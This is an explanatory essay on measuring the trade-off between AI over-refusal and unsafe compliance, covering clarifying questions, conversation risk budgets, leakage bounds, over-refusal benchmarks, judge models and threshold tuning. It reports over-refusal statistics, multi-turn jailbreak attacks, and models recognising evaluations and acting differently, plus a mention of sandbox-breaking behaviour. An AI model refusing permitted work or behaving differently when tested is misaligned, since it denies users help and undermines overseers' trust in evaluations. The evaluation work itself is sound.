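Without special instructions, models rarely ask clarifying questions. In a check for *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), two people read 100 requests that lacked important details, each shown next to its complete version, which made the missing details easier to spot. Each person would have asked a question on at least 96% of them, while Qwen3.5-27B asked on about 2% of such requests. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models often answer a question even though, when asked to judge it, they correctly label it as ambiguous. The highest rates of clarifying questions were around 5%, and they fell when the model also received supporting documents. A deployer whose agent looks things up before replying should therefore expect even fewer questions.

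Some of this is deliberate. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes OpenAI's specification for its models, which tells the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. By default, the assistant should attempt an answer and mention what further information would help, unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear. This default suits a request for a poem, where a wrong guess wastes a few seconds, but a wrong guess about whether someone means harm can incur the penalty *k*.

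A deployer can use the system prompt to change how often a model gives a clarifying reply. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of instruction. Instructions to clarify raised the share of clarifying replies from 32.3% to 47.4%. The 32.3% is surprisingly high next to the 2% and 5% above. The different requests may explain some of the gap, but so may the labels, which came mainly from a small model that saw only the reply. On a sample of 105 replies, the labels matched a human rater's 69% of the time.

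More questions did not mean better judgement. Gupta and Tanwisuth used signal detection theory, which separates a model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones from its general readiness to refuse. If *H* is the share of unsafe requests it refuses, *F* the share of safe requests it refuses, and *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, the two measures are

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *criterion* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

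A higher *d*′ means better discrimination, and a lower criterion means more refusals of both safe and unsafe requests. The average *d*′ was 2.28 with instructions to clarify and 2.46 with instructions to answer directly. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which counted an unsafe request as missed if the model asked about it instead of refusing.

Spelling out the instructions and adding a default for unclear cases mostly made the models refuse more. The criterion fell from 0.506 to 0.363, while *d*′ hardly changed. At those averages, the share of unsafe requests a model refuses would rise from about 75% to 80%, and the share of safe ones from about 4.6% to 5.8%. The study tested the three commercial models on only 28 to 30 requests each, so a deployer using one of them should repeat the test.

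Real users also give bad replies. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) simulates users who answer vaguely, wander off topic, contradict themselves, get facts wrong or refuse to answer. Models kept questioning the users who refused, and so did badly with them. Yet according to the survey of related work in *AgentAbstain* (2026), the same benchmark found that ten models generally asked too few questions, and that this got worse as the conversation went on.

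*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the principle behind the formula above by having the agent ask a question when the value of the reply outweighs the burden of asking. But its simulated user knows exactly what they meant and helps the agent work it out. A harmful user wants to mislead the agent about their intent, so success with cooperative users is weak evidence of safety.

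### What a stated purpose changes

Users often say why they want something without being asked. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested how these explanations affect models' responses to computer security requests, where the same knowledge serves defenders and attackers. Five models received 50 tasks, both on their own and preceded by one of four explanations: a lab assignment, a job on a security team, a penetration test for a client (an authorised attack to find weaknesses), or a benchmark.

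GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash barely changed. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but its help with safe ones fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%, depending on the explanation. GPT-5.6 Terra became easier to persuade, and its refusals of risky requests fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%. The lab assignment explanation had the largest effect on both Opus 5.5 and Terra, and it didn't increase Terra's help with safe requests.

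So an honest explanation made one model less useful, while another became less safe when given an explanation that anyone could invent. A clarifying question in the deployer's own software may also have no effect on the decision to refuse, because 99.5% of the refusals by closed models in the main experiment came from the provider's content filters or from a switch to another model.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, would largely ignore stated intent. They rate a request by how much it contributes to an attack, how much harm the attack could do, how technically complex the request is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. That frequency can be used to estimate *p*, and a liar can't change it by inventing a better story. But an honest specialist with an unusual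 request gets no credit for a true explanation.

### How risk adds up over a conversation

The safety game solves its program for one message at a time, so its limit covers one turn. Suppose each reply in a conversation has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others. Over 20 turns, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is

1 − 0.995²⁰ = 9.5%.

To hold the total to 1%, each turn may carry only about 0.05%.

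*TRACE* (2026) gives two bounds on the total risk of a conversation that hold even though real turns are not independent. The total risk is at most the sum of the risks at each turn, so 20 turns at 0.05% each carry a total risk of at most 1%. If each turn carries a risk of at least 0.5% when nothing has gone wrong before it, the total risk over 20 turns is at least 9.5%.

Safety guarantees also shrink as conversations get longer. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) calculates that a guarantee of 95% safety per turn becomes 60% over 10 turns, 36% over 20 and 8% over 50. A deployer who needs a 90% guarantee for the whole conversation has to end it after two turns. These are worst cases, and the actual safety rate may be much higher, but the deployer can't promise that it is.

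### Fixed, declining and history-dependent budgets

A deployer who wants to keep a conversation within 1% has to decide how to divide that allowance among the turns. A simple option is a fixed budget, which gives every turn the same amount, such as 0.05% for 20 turns. But a 40-turn conversation can then reach 2%, and a three-turn conversation leaves most of the allowance unused.

A declining budget works for a conversation of any length. If turn *t* gets an allowance of 1%/[*t*(*t* + 1)], the total never exceeds 1%. But the first turn gets the largest allowance, when the agent knows least about the user. If a nurse explains the situation in the fourth message, the agent's reply gets a tenth of the first turn's allowance.

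With a history-dependent budget, the system subtracts the estimated risk of each reply from the 1% and carries the rest forward. The table shows the most risk each rule would allow on a given turn, assuming that earlier turns under the history-dependent budget were harmless and used 0.001% each.

| Budget | Turn 1 | Turn 8 | Turn 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Declining | 0.5% | 0.014% | 0.0024% |
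| Account | 1% | 0.993% | 0.981% |

The account wastes the least of the allowed risk, because small talk uses almost none of it. But a patient user can leave the account nearly full and then use it on one very risky reply, so the deployer should also limit the risk on each turn. Once the account is empty, the agent can send only fallbacks, even if the user's next question is about parking. Subtracting each reply's score from the account makes sense only if the scores are probabilities of harm. The safety game's scores are logarithmic, so adding them up would not give the risk of a conversation.

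The scorer also has to read the whole conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes how a conversation can gradually become unsafe even when every exchange passes its own check. It proposes a running score that combines how far the subject has moved, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the model is becoming more compliant. A deployer with text-only access can build something like this, since its software already stores the conversation. But a toxicologist's routine questions may also steadily accumulate sensitive information, so the score needs testing on long, legitimate conversations too.

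### When a safe reply makes the next turn riskier

All three budgets treat a reply as finished once the system has sent it. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model what the user does next. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a move, and a follower sees it and responds. Here the defender leads with a reply, and the attacker follows with a new message chosen to exploit it. The state of the game is the whole conversation so far.

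In Han and Zhu's example, a user asks the agent to play a dangerous character. Accepting leads to a harmful reply, and refusing ends the danger. The agent can also decline the request and offer a safer tip. This seems both safe and informative, but it keeps the conversation going, and the attacker can build the next message on the tip. To find the best reply, Han and Zhu work backwards from the end of the conversation, valuing each reply by what the attacker could do after it.

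Their payoffs leave out helpfulness. The defender loses one point if the attacker succeeds and gets zero otherwise, whether the conversation was useful or blocked, so refusing everything is a perfect strategy. Adding *r* and *k* from the signalling game makes the model more useful to a deployer.

Suppose a safer tip gives an honest user a benefit of 0.6 and is harmless in itself, but raises a harmful user's chance of success on the next turn from 2% to 20%. With *k* = 9, the tip beats a refusal only when

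0.6(1 − *p*) > 9 × 0.18 × *p*,

which means *p* must be below 27%. A selector that looks at one turn sees a benefit and no risk, and sends the tip to everybody.

Han and Zhu's game also assumes that the defender knows it is facing an attacker, while a real agent has to estimate *p* and update it during the conversation. They acknowledge that nobody can compute the full solution, because there is no limit to what a user might type. A deployer could approximate one step of the solution by having another model write a few likely follow-ups to each candidate reply, then scoring the agent's replies to those follow-ups. With ten candidates and five follow-ups each, the agent has to generate and score 50 more replies before the user sees anything, so this makes sense only for conversations that already look doubtful.

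### What many replies reveal together

People can piece together harmful knowledge from answers that are each acceptable on their own. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes limiting what the replies reveal about a forbidden answer, whether or not any single reply is harmful.

They measure this by how much the replies change the asker's beliefs. If the asker gave a forbidden answer probability *b* before the conversation and *b*′ after it, the leakage is

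*b*′ × log(*b*′/*b*),

added up over all forbidden answers and averaged over the replies the system might send. Going from 10% to 50% confidence gives a leakage of 0.80 with natural logarithms. Going from 0.1% to 0.5% gives 0.008, because the asker still has almost no idea.

A system meets the limit ε if the expected leakage from one reply is at most ε for any question and for any starting beliefs the user might hold from a chosen set. Glukhov and colleagues prove that *k* replies then leak at most *k*ε plus a term for how the replies depend on one another. That term is zero if the replies are independent given the user's starting beliefs. The proof covers users who open a new conversation for each question, which would reset a budget that the deployer keeps per conversation.

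The deployer can meet the per-reply limit ε by sending the model's reply with probability *t* and an empty message otherwise, where *t* is ε divided by the worst leakage any reply could cause, capped at 1. Suppose the worst leakage is 0.80, and the deployer wants 20 independent replies to leak no more than 0.80 in total. Each reply may then leak at most 0.04, so *t* is 5%. Honest users' expected benefit also falls to 5%, since empty messages are worth nothing to them. This rule applies the same *t* to every message, so the deployer would want to use it only for a few dangerous subjects.

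A cleverer method could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit for all of them. Take an honest user who also wants to learn something. The information this user gains from a reply is at most

ε + *U* + *V*.

*U* is how uncertain someone who knew the attacker's beliefs about the forbidden question would still be about the honest user's answer. *V* is how much the attacker learns about permitted answers from the reply. The limit uses the forbidden question and attacker that make *U* + *V* smallest.

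For the parent with the chemistry experiment, *U* is large, because a person can infer almost nothing about baking soda from knowing about poison gas. The limit therefore leaves plenty of room for a good answer. For the nurse, *U* is zero, because the nurse wants the same number that the system must hide from someone planning an overdose. If the reply also gives no information about permitted answers, the nurse can learn at most ε.

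A deployer can't calculate these quantities from its logs, because nobody knows what a stranger believed before asking. The theorem is more useful for finding subjects where better wording won't help. It also assumes that the system applies the same rule to the nurse and the attacker. A hospital login lets the deployer apply a different rule to the nurse, though the model behind the interface may still refuse to give the number.

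## Measuring the balance

Many safety tests contain only harmful requests, so they don't measure whether a model still answers harmless ones. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a training method by its attack success rate, the share of malicious requests that a model fails to refuse. Under one standard attack, the method cut the rate for a DeepSeek model from 59.3% to zero, but a model that refused every message would also score zero.

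The evaluation also covered harmless use by testing the trained models on mathematics and science problems, which a program that refuses every request would fail. But these tests can miss unnecessary refusals. A geometry problem doesn't sound dangerous, so a model can solve it and still refuse a toxicology student's legitimate question.

### Four measurements of one system

A deployer needs at least four measurements, all taken at the same settings:

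| Measurement | Requests to test | The failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe compliance | Harmful | Answering everything |
| Over-refusal | Harmless but alarming | Reacting to words like "kill" or "poison" |
| Quality | Ordinary | Giving everyone a vague overview |
| Usefulness of refusals | Those the agent rightly declines | Saying only "I can't help with that" |

Quality needs its own row because a vague answer is neither a refusal nor unsafe, so an agent that gave only general advice could do very well on the first two measurements and still be useless. For refusals, a rating scale like the three-point one in the safety game experiments is enough if someone checks what the ratings mean.

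Clarifying questions and handovers to another model don't fit neatly into any row, so the deployer should count them separately. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers used different methods to score Claude Fable 5, which hands some requests to a weaker model. Artificial Analysis included the weaker model's answers in a blended score. Vals AI published one score that included them and another that treated every refusal as a failure. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks and recorded switches to the weaker model in a separate log, so a tester who read only the replies could have missed the switches.

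### How researchers build over-refusal tests

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote XSTest's 250 safe prompts by hand, along with 200 unsafe prompts that resemble them. "How do I kill a Python process?" is one of the safe ones, since it asks how to stop a computer program. Other safe prompts use figures of speech or mention violent historical events. The labels are reliable because the researchers chose prompts that almost anyone would call safe, but for the same reason XSTest contains few hard cases like the nurse's question about a lethal dose. It is also small enough that one refusal moves the over-refusal rate by 0.4 percentage points.

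OR-Bench, which Cui, Chiang and colleagues released in 2024, has about 80,000 harmless prompts. They had a language model write harmful requests and turn them into harmless ones that still sounded dangerous. A panel of models then voted on which rewrites were actually harmless. This takes little human work, but the labels depend on how cautious the panel is. If the panel votes that a routine toxicology question is harmful, the benchmark leaves it out.

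OR-Bench also has a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that several models of the time refused. It separates cautious models from relaxed ones well. Because the prompts were chosen for being refused, a model that refuses 30% of them may refuse fewer than 3% of customers.

A fixed list also becomes less useful over time, because laboratories can train on it. ORFuzz, a 2025 tool from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, instead searches for new cases by fuzzing, a software-testing method that alters a program's inputs until one makes it fail. ORFuzz counts refusing a harmless request as a failure. Other recent tests cover a single field in more depth, such as *CyberDualEval* for computer security.

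Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, sort prompts into harmful, clearly harmless, and harmless but easily mistaken for harmful. A test set needs all three, because without the last group, a model that reacts only to alarming words will look well balanced.

### What the laboratories report

Laboratories release most new models with a system card or model card that describes the tests they ran before release. On its evaluations hub, OpenAI pairs an automatic check for replies that break its policy, "not_unsafe", with one for compliance with harmless requests, "not_overrefuse". OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both kinds of error, including in severe cases where the danger lay in the context and not in an explicit request. The harder test requests came from real use and from people hired to attack the model. OpenAI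 published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, after again changing which requests its models refuse.

Claude's results vary by model and subject. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless replies to harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. A month earlier, the company had reported that on security-related tests in Claude Code, its programming tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

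According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocked requests for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, than for Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi noted some decline on the card's harmlessness tests but suspected that the marking scheme was often wrong to fault the model.

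Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, gives results as changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro. It describes unjustified refusals as low and reports a 0.10-point change in one automated text-safety score. A deployer can't tell from that change whether the model fails on one in a hundred harmful requests or one in ten thousand.

Even absolute rates would give a deployer only a starting point. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its consumer service, than through the API with no system prompt, because claude.ai's system prompt includes safety instructions. If a company builds on the API and writes its own instructions, no system card describes how the model behaves under them.

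### An audit of both errors

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 models with public weights. They ran four benchmarks, including OR-Bench and XSTest, and collected more than 7 million replies. A judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, labelled each reply as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. Here are some of the results on OR-Bench:

| Model | Over-refusal | Unsafe compliance |
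|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The reported range of over-refusal is 0.26% to 40.70%, though three models in the full table are below 0.26%. Airavata, an Indian model, refused two in five harmless requests and still gave unsafe help with more than one in ten harmful ones.

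Only Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B are on the frontier in this table. Every other model in the audit, including those not shown here, does no better than one of these two on either error and worse on at least one. So Llama-3-8B's caution gained it nothing that Qwen-2.5-32B didn't have at a sixty-fifth of the over-refusal rate. (The zero for Qwen-2.5-32B isn't exact. The audit's error margins imply about 650 harmful prompts, and a model with no failures on 650 prompts could still have a true rate of nearly 0.5%.)

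Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two errors was practically zero (−0.032). Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate gives essentially no information about how it handles harmful requests. Their data don't support a conclusion that strong, because with 21 models the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate trade-off is still possible.

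One model, Airavata, also has a very large effect on the correlation. Leaving out Llama-3.3-70B, the judge, from the full table of 22 models reproduces the published figure, but leaving out Airavata instead gives −0.38. Correlating the models' ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values, gives −0.32 with all 22 included. Airavata alone is enough to show that frequent refusals don't guarantee safety, but the audit doesn't show that caution and safety are unrelated.

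Over-refusal rates also depend on the benchmark. Airavata's was 40.70% on OR-Bench but only 1.56% on XSTest. The XSTest figures are probably wrong, because every XSTest rate in the table corresponds to a whole number of prompts out of 450, the size of the full test. Over-refusal should be a share of the 250 safe prompts, and unsafe compliance a share of the 200 unsafe ones. If Al Hasan and Biswas divided by 450 throughout, Llama-3-8B refused 7.6% of the safe prompts instead of 4.2%, and DeepSeek-R1-7B complied with 28% of the unsafe ones instead of 12.4%.

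Average error rates also hide differences between groups. On ToxiGen, a benchmark about hate speech, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Airavata's unsafe compliance rate on the same benchmark was 4.2% overall, but 9.0% for prompts about mental disability. Deployers should therefore break down both error rates by topic and by the groups that users mention.

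### How a trade-off and no correlation can both hold

In 2024, Cui and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful prompts on OR-Bench also had a strong tendency to refuse more harmless ones. Their result differs from the audit's partly because they counted refusals of both kinds of prompt, while Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe content. In the audit, a model that answered a harmful prompt by correcting its premise counted as safe even though it had not refused. Models trained to give safe alternatives can do little harm while seldom refusing either kind of prompt.

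The two results could differ even with identical counting. Suppose a system gives every request a danger score and refuses those above a threshold. Scores for harmless and harmful requests each follow a normal curve, and *d*′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, as in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study of system prompts. Four such systems might look like this:

| System | *d*′ | Threshold | Over-refusal | Unsafe compliance |
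|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Lenient | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| B | 2 | Strict | 30.9% | 6.7% |
| C | 3 | Middle | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| D | 1 | Middle | 30.9% | 30.9% |

A and B are the same system at two thresholds, so moving from one to the other lowers one error and raises the other. C does well on both errors because it separates the requests better, and D does badly on both because it separates them worse. The correlation between the two errors is exactly zero across all four, but surveying only A and B would suggest a perfect trade-off, and surveying only C and D would suggest that the errors always rise together.

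A deployer usually controls the threshold, so it faces the trade-off regardless of what a survey of models finds. To avoid it, the deployer needs a better scorer, better candidates or a better model. Chen, Hao and colleagues give an example of improving the model through training. They found that examples of harmful requests push a model towards refusing harmless requests that look similar. Their method removes the part of what the model learns about harmless requests that overlaps most with what it learns about refusing. Compared with the next-best methods, it improved over-refusal scores by up to 14.03% and safety by up to 1.20%.

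Evidence on commercial models comes from Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, who ran 46 tests on 121 models. Their over-refusal score combines XSTest, OR-Bench, a set of plainly harmless prompts and a set based on real use. A higher score means fewer needless refusals. It had a correlation of −0.39 with resistance to jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety training) and −0.22 with safety on direct requests. The newest models below date from 2025:

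| Model | Few needless refusals | Jailbreak resistance | Safety on direct requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 51.4 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5 | 87.9 | 90.2 | 95.6 |
| Claude 3.5 | 67.2 | 70.5 | 99.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 82.3 | 98.5 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.4 | 70.3 | 93.2 |

Deniz and colleagues call the negative correlations a "safety tax" and write that it forces providers to choose between protection and usefulness. That seems about right for OpenAI's models, since GPT-5 resists jailbreaks far better than GPT-4o but refuses more harmless requests. But Claude 4.5 improved on Claude 3.5 by 28 points in resisting jailbreaks and 15 points in avoiding needless refusals, and lost only 2.3 points on direct requests. A correlation of −0.39 also accounts for only about 15% of the variation in jailbreak resistance between models, which leaves a lot of room for better engineering.

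They also tried to find an overall winner, but the answer depended on the weights. They ranked the top 15 models for six kinds of user, such as a hospital or a programming service. Switching from one kind of user to another reversed 27% of the pairwise orderings on average, and GPT-4o's best and worst rankings were 13 places apart. A deployer who relies on someone else's overall ranking also adopts their priorities.

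A model with a good average score can still do badly in some categories, and an attacker needs only the worst one. In the jailbreak tests, the gap between a model's best and worst categories averaged 47 points.

### Judges and labels

Nobody can read millions of replies, so researchers have language models mark them. Al Hasan and Biswas marked everything a second time with Qwen2.5-32B. The two judges' rates had a correlation of 0.990 on over-refusal but only 0.356 on harmful compliance. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful compliance was 0.11% by the first judge's marks and 1.12% by the second's. Most disagreements involved replies with disclaimers or indirect help, where it is hard to say what counts as harmful.

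When harm is rare, a small error by the judge is enough to produce a tenfold gap. If a judge catches every unsafe reply but wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, a true rate of 0.11% comes out as 1.11%. A deployer can correct for this by having people label a sample. Let *s* be the share of unsafe replies that the judge catches and *f* the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. Then

true rate = (measured rate − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

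If the judge flags 6% of replies, catches 80% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, the true rate of unsafe replies is (0.06 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 5.1%. If it flags only 2%, the estimate is zero, but a slightly different false-flag rate would change that estimate substantially. At such low rates, people have to read every flagged reply and a sample of the others.

The audit's human check was small, and its figures are puzzling. One of the two researchers read 50 replies on which the judges had disagreed, and agreed with the first judge on 47 and the second on 41. If the judges gave conflicting labels each time, those figures could total at most 50, but they total 88. Perhaps many of the disagreements were about whether a safe reply was a refusal, and the check compared only "safe" with "unsafe".

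A deployer should also avoid using one model as both scorer and judge. If the selector sends only replies that Llama-Guard rates safe, and Llama-Guard then judges those replies, measured unsafe compliance will be zero because the selector has already removed every reply the judge would flag. Yet Llama-Guard missed 42% of the unsafe replies on SORRY-Bench. The safety game's test on everyday requests has a milder form of this problem, because Llama-Guard supplied both the scores used to choose replies and the reported risk.

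In aiXamine, OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B is both a judge and one of the models tested, and it ranked sixth. Deniz and colleagues rescored the whole suite with two general-purpose judges and found near-perfect agreement, so favouritism probably made little difference there. A deployer can run the same check on a few hundred replies, using a judge from a different laboratory.

Even a perfect judge needs a policy to apply. A test labelled before OpenAI relaxed its rules on general advice about crime would count some answers that are now correct as unsafe compliance. Labels made for one deployer may also be wrong for another. Two people should independently label each request using the deployer's own policy. If they disagree, the policy is probably unclear, and clarifying it is better than averaging the labels.

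### Small samples, rare harm and F1

In the safety game's test on everyday requests, the win rates of 93% and 97% came from 50 requests. Their standard errors are 3.6 and 2.4 points, so the 4-point difference has a standard error of 4.3 points. Two equally good systems would differ by at least 4 points about a third of the time.

Testing both systems on the same requests helps, but not enough here. Even if the systems differed only on the two extra wins, both would go to the same system by chance half the time. The usual 5% standard requires at least six requests that favour one system and none that favour the other. If each system were tested on a separate set of requests, a deployer would need about 460 requests per system for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 93% and 97%.

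When harmful requests are rare, a low over-refusal rate looks better than it is. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and the agent refuses 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful, and the agent refuses 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about 20 for each harmful request.

This may still be worthwhile. Stopping one poisoning is worth making twenty people rephrase a question about bleach, but it may not be worth causing twenty patients to give up on a health service. A deployer who reads only "2% over-refusal" may not realise there is a choice to make.

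F1, the score that Deng and colleagues used to compare safety classifiers, hides this choice. It is

F1 = 2*C*/(2*C* + *M* + *W*),

where *C* is the number of harmful texts caught, *M* the number missed and *W* the number of harmless texts wrongly flagged. A miss and a false alarm cost the same. On a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, a classifier that misses 30 and wrongly flags 5 has an F1 of 0.80. So does one that misses 10 and wrongly flags 35. The first would let through three times as much harm and the second would annoy seven times as many people.

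F1 also changes with the share of harmful texts. If only 1 text in 1,000 is harmful, the same two classifiers score 0.027 and 0.005. A deployer should ask for the two error rates instead, because it can combine them with the share of harmful texts in its own traffic and its own view of how serious each kind of error is.

### Conversations and recognisable tests

Most of the tests above score a single reply to a single message. Needless refusals add up over a conversation, just as unsafe replies do. If an agent refuses 2% of harmless messages, independently at each turn, about a third of harmless 20-turn conversations will contain at least one refusal.

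Single-turn tests also miss some good behaviour. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns earlier in a conversation than previous models, for instance by asking what a program is for before writing it. A single-turn test has to count that question as either a refusal or compliance, although it is neither.

Laboratories now test conversations too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card has separate sections for fixed jailbreak prompts and for attacks over several turns. Anthropic added a multi-turn test on election integrity for Opus 5, which gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8 did. A deployer needs to test long harmless conversations as well as attacks.

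Current models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI saw more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to a passage of its card quoted by thezvi. Real messages, with their typing errors and missing context, are probably harder to recognise as a test than polished benchmark prompts.

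### A procedure for a deployer

The deployer can start with a random sample of 2,000 real messages, with personal details removed and labels from two people. This sample gives the over-refusal rate and the quality of replies as customers experience them. It is too small to measure unsafe compliance, because if 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, it will contain only about two harmful messages. The deployer has to look for more harmful messages in blocked traffic and complaints, and get the rest from human testers or from an attacker model like the one in AdvGame.

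Each harmful request should be paired with a harmless one that is worded as similarly as possible. For example, a request for a way to gas a room with cleaning products could be paired with a question about which products never to use together. An agent that refuses both is reacting to the vocabulary. A few hundred pairs are enough to compare settings, and some of them should be whole conversations. Half of the pairs should be set aside for testing the chosen threshold, because it will look better on the requests used to choose it than on new ones.

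Next, sweep the threshold. The candidates and their scores don't depend on it, so the system can generate and score them once, people or a checked judge can label them once, and only the selector has to run again at each setting. The deployer should include the model's ordinary reply as one of the options, since a selector that can't beat it isn't worth its cost. The results might look like this, with invented numbers and with over-refusal measured on ordinary traffic:

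| Setting | Over-refusal | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.5% | 30% |
| Middle | 2% | 10% |
| Middle, with older instructions | 5% | 12% |
| Strict | 8% | 3% |

The deployer can plot each setting as a point, with over-refusal on one axis and unsafe compliance on the other. The older instructions are worse than the middle setting on both errors, so the deployer can drop them. The other three settings form the frontier. Each point also needs an error bar. With 200 harmful requests, an unsafe compliance rate of 10% has a standard error of about two points, so two settings at 10% and 12% might be equally safe.

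To choose a point on the frontier, the deployer has to say what each error costs. Let a needless refusal cost 1 and an unsafe answer cost *c*. With one harmful request in a thousand, the cost per 1,000 requests is

999 × over-refusal + *c* × unsafe compliance.

This comes to about 5 + 0.3*c* for the lenient setting, 20 + 0.1*c* for the middle one and 80 + 0.03*c* for the strict one. The lenient setting has the lowest total if *c* is below about 75, and the strict setting has the lowest if *c* is above about 860. Anyone who picks the middle setting is implicitly treating one unsafe answer as being as bad as somewhere between 75 and 860 needless refusals. Many people dislike putting a number on harm, but it is better to write the number down so that a colleague or a regulator can challenge it. The most dangerous subjects still need their own limits.

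Before launch, the deployer should run the chosen setting once on the held-out pairs, and check the quality of ordinary replies and the usefulness of refusals at that setting. If unsafe compliance is much higher than it was during the sweep, the deployer has probably overfitted the threshold to the pairs used there.

These measurements have to be repeated whenever the provider changes the model, because results can differ considerably between versions. In Al Hasan and Biswas's table, over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 11.12% for Llama-3-8B to 3.67% for Llama-3.1-8B, although they suggest that one version of a model is a reasonable guide to the rest of its family. A provider may also change a model without renaming it. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported the August cut in biology handovers, after which the model was still called Fable 5.

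The deployer can catch such changes by running a fixed set of requests every week and comparing the replies with the saved ones. A rise in over-refusal from 2% to 4% is clearly distinguishable from chance with 1,000 harmless requests, but not with 100. When the provider announces a new version in advance, the deployer can run the old and new models side by side and sweep the threshold again before switching, since a threshold that suited the old model's scores may be far too strict or too loose for the new one's.
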